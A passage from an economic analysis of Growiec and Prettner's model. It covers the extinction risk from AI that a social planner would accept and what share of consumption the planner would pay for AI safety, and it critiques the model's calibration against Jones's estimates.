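| 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

In the top row, welfare with AI is infinite. At a discount rate of 0.2%, welfare without AI is infinite too, so the planner cannot compare the two. Growiec and Prettner prefer η = 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, which makes the highest acceptable risk 0.28%. If AI were certain to cause extinction after a delay, the planner would accept it only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover.

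The very low figures for η above 1 depend on an assumption about how good life is today. The welfare function is

u(C) = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η)

where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum people need to survive, and death counts as zero. Working backwards from the published results, C must start at about 47,000, which looks like yearly consumption in dollars set against a minimum of one dollar. At η = 1.5 the ceiling on welfare is 2, and people today already have 1.99. Almost no growth could then be worth any risk.

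This also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones infers six from what Americans pay for safety. If C starts at 16 instead, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, and the highest acceptable risk at η = 1.5 rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to remove the risk. They use η = 1 because at higher values the planner would give up almost everything. With a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year forever. This result is more robust, since setting the value of a year of life at six years of consumption lowers it only to 80%.

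The payment is slightly less extreme than it sounds, because consumption growing at 30% a year rises eightfold in about seven years. People who gave up seven-eighths of their consumption would always consume what they would otherwise have consumed about seven years earlier. At first, though, they would have only an eighth of what they consume now.

Smaller risks also justify large payments. Suppose there is a 1% chance of immediate extinction and, if humanity survives that, a 1% chance that the AI turns against human interests and causes extinction fifty years later. At the same rates, the planner would give up 25% of consumption to avoid both dangers. The figure ranges from 12% to 98%, depending on the discount rate and growth.

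Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, citing an estimate of about $50 million for 2020. But their planner buys complete safety, and their model has no curve like Jones's relating spending to risk reduction. If the spending only halved a 10% risk, the planner would pay at most about two-thirds of consumption, down from 87.5%, and if it didn't lower the risk at all, the planner would pay nothing.
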